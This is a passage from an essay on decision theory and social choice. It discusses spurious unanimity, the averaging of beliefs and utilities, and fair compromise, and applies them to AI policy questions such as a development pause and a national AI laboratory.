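Both people favour the action, although averaging their beliefs and stakes gives it a value of −1. That value doesn't depend on the averaged probability of 50%, because whatever happens, one person gains 10, the other loses 10 and each also loses 1, which leaves them worse off in total.

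Mongin calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. His example is a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope the bridge will bring in so many products and people that their old way of life disappears. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an organization deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give their unanimity no weight.

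*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each rates winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 83%. They can't both be right, and whoever wins, the average of their ratings is −2. The paper concludes only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should prevent it.

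The same thing can happen when people choose a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds majority rule, because each side believes more than two thirds of voters agree with it.

Counting the perspectives in favour of an AI policy can hide disagreement about what the policy would do. Suppose two advisers both recommend a national AI laboratory. One wants faster progress and expects the laboratory to speed it up. The other wants slower progress and expects bureaucracy to hold the researchers back. A count would record two perspectives in favour and none against, but at least one adviser is wrong about the laboratory's effect. If either persuaded the other about that effect, they would no longer agree on the policy.

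Different reasons can strengthen a shared conclusion if they are compatible. In Sinick's example, the arguments that a quantitative degree raises earnings were different but could all be true at once. Mongin treats any unanimity without shared reasons as spurious, which is probably too strict for someone weighing arguments, because whether the reasons conflict matters more than whether they are shared.

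To find out, we can ask whether each perspective would still favour the action if the others were right about the facts. If A accepted B's estimate of 20%, A would expect to lose 6, plus a further 1, and so would oppose the action. If every perspective passes this test, their agreement deserves more weight, unless they all rely on the same evidence.

In the standard theory, cases like A and B's are common. Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many possible actions that both would favour for conflicting reasons. Such cases make it hard for a planner to respect every unanimous preference, and earlier theorems showed that a planner who must do so has to let one person's beliefs or values dictate the result.

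Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves a similar result for people who regard many probabilities as plausible to different degrees. The planner has to ignore someone unless there is an assignment of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. Even a slight difference between people's most plausible beliefs can force the planner to do this. These theorems are a reason to stop treating every unanimous preference as binding, since the alternative is to ignore some people entirely.

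### Noisy moral judgments

Someone who believes in moral truths can reply that moral intuitions are noisy signals of them, so averaging should cancel some of the noise. This is plausible for narrow questions with a fixed scale, such as how many months in prison a particular theft deserves. If a judge would give six months in the morning and ten in the afternoon, at least some of the difference is noise. Averaging the two answers may bring the judge closer to the sentence they would choose on careful reflection, which is useful even if there is no moral truth beyond that.

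The reply is weaker for large moral questions, because people in the same society tend to share their mistakes. Where most people accepted slavery, averaging their intuitions would have preserved the error. Forecasters can sometimes discover a shared bias by checking outcomes, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on a moral view.

### Separating facts from values

Much disagreement about strategy is factual, and people can average their factual estimates even if they can't average their plans. Gilboa and colleagues observe that nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different beliefs about how to achieve them. *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which all the participants considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause would mean, whether it was possible and whether it would make things better or worse.

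A government can ask its advisers to estimate the effects of a pause instead of asking whether they support one, and then use its own values to judge whether those effects justify the pause. Suppose one adviser thinks a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and another thinks it would raise the risk by 2 points because less careful rivals would catch up. Their average estimate is a reduction of 4 points. If the government considers a catastrophe a loss of 100 and a pause a loss of 5, the pause isn't worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 4. If it considers a catastrophe a loss of 200, the pause is worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected loss of 8.

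Averaging experts' judgements before choosing an option can lead to a different decision than having each expert choose first. Gilboa and colleagues cite Howard Raiffa's 1968 point that every expert might prefer one option even though the experts' averaged probabilities and averaged utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

Gilboa and colleagues support this approach with a theorem. They require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' results. Society's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities must be a weighted combination of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and on its own it allows someone's weight to be zero. Somebody still has to decide how much each person's values count and how to put them on a common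 scale.

Averaging can also mislead on purely factual questions. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, which means zero or two. If 10% of the balls are white, someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the other person must also have drawn white for the number to be even. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%.

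If both people say 10%, the average is 10%. But an observer who understands the game can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. If the two people heard each other's estimates, they would reach the same conclusion. Advisers on AI rarely have evidence that fits together so neatly, but the example shows why a decision-maker should ask what the advisers' estimates are based on before averaging them.

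### Compromise without accuracy

A compromise can be a good idea even if it is no more likely to be correct than any of the views behind it. Two friends might take turns choosing a restaurant because it's fair, not because they think it will show them which food is better.

Gilboa and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, and it doesn't depend on whether the minority is right. They write that a majority should not disregard the opinions and desires of minorities, and that ignoring them may also cause instability and inefficiency if power shifts frequently between opposing parties.

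Two groups can compromise fairly by each deciding the question it cares about more, rather than by blending plans that work badly together. Suppose they disagree about a pause in AI development and about whether developers should publish their research. The first group values getting its way at 10 on the pause and 2 on publication, and the second at 2 and 10. If a halfway policy on each question gave both groups half the value of getting their way, each group would get 6. If the first group decides on the pause and the second on publication, each gets 10. Such a trade works only if the two policies are compatible.

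People can also hedge between moral views when they are unsure which is right, for example by choosing an option that is not terrible under any of them. Two proposals for deciding under such uncertainty are maximising expected moral value and using a moral parliament, in which imagined delegates for different moral theories bargain. A person can adopt either without claiming that the average of several moral theories is closer to the truth.

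Fairness also requires weighting people's interests differently from their predictions. Ten forecasters who use the same model and make the same mistakes deserve little more weight than one, but ten people who would lose their jobs under a policy have ten jobs at stake, even if they all oppose it for the same reasons. If those people have forecast AI's effect on employment poorly, a government has reason to discount their next forecast, but losing a job would matter just as much to them.
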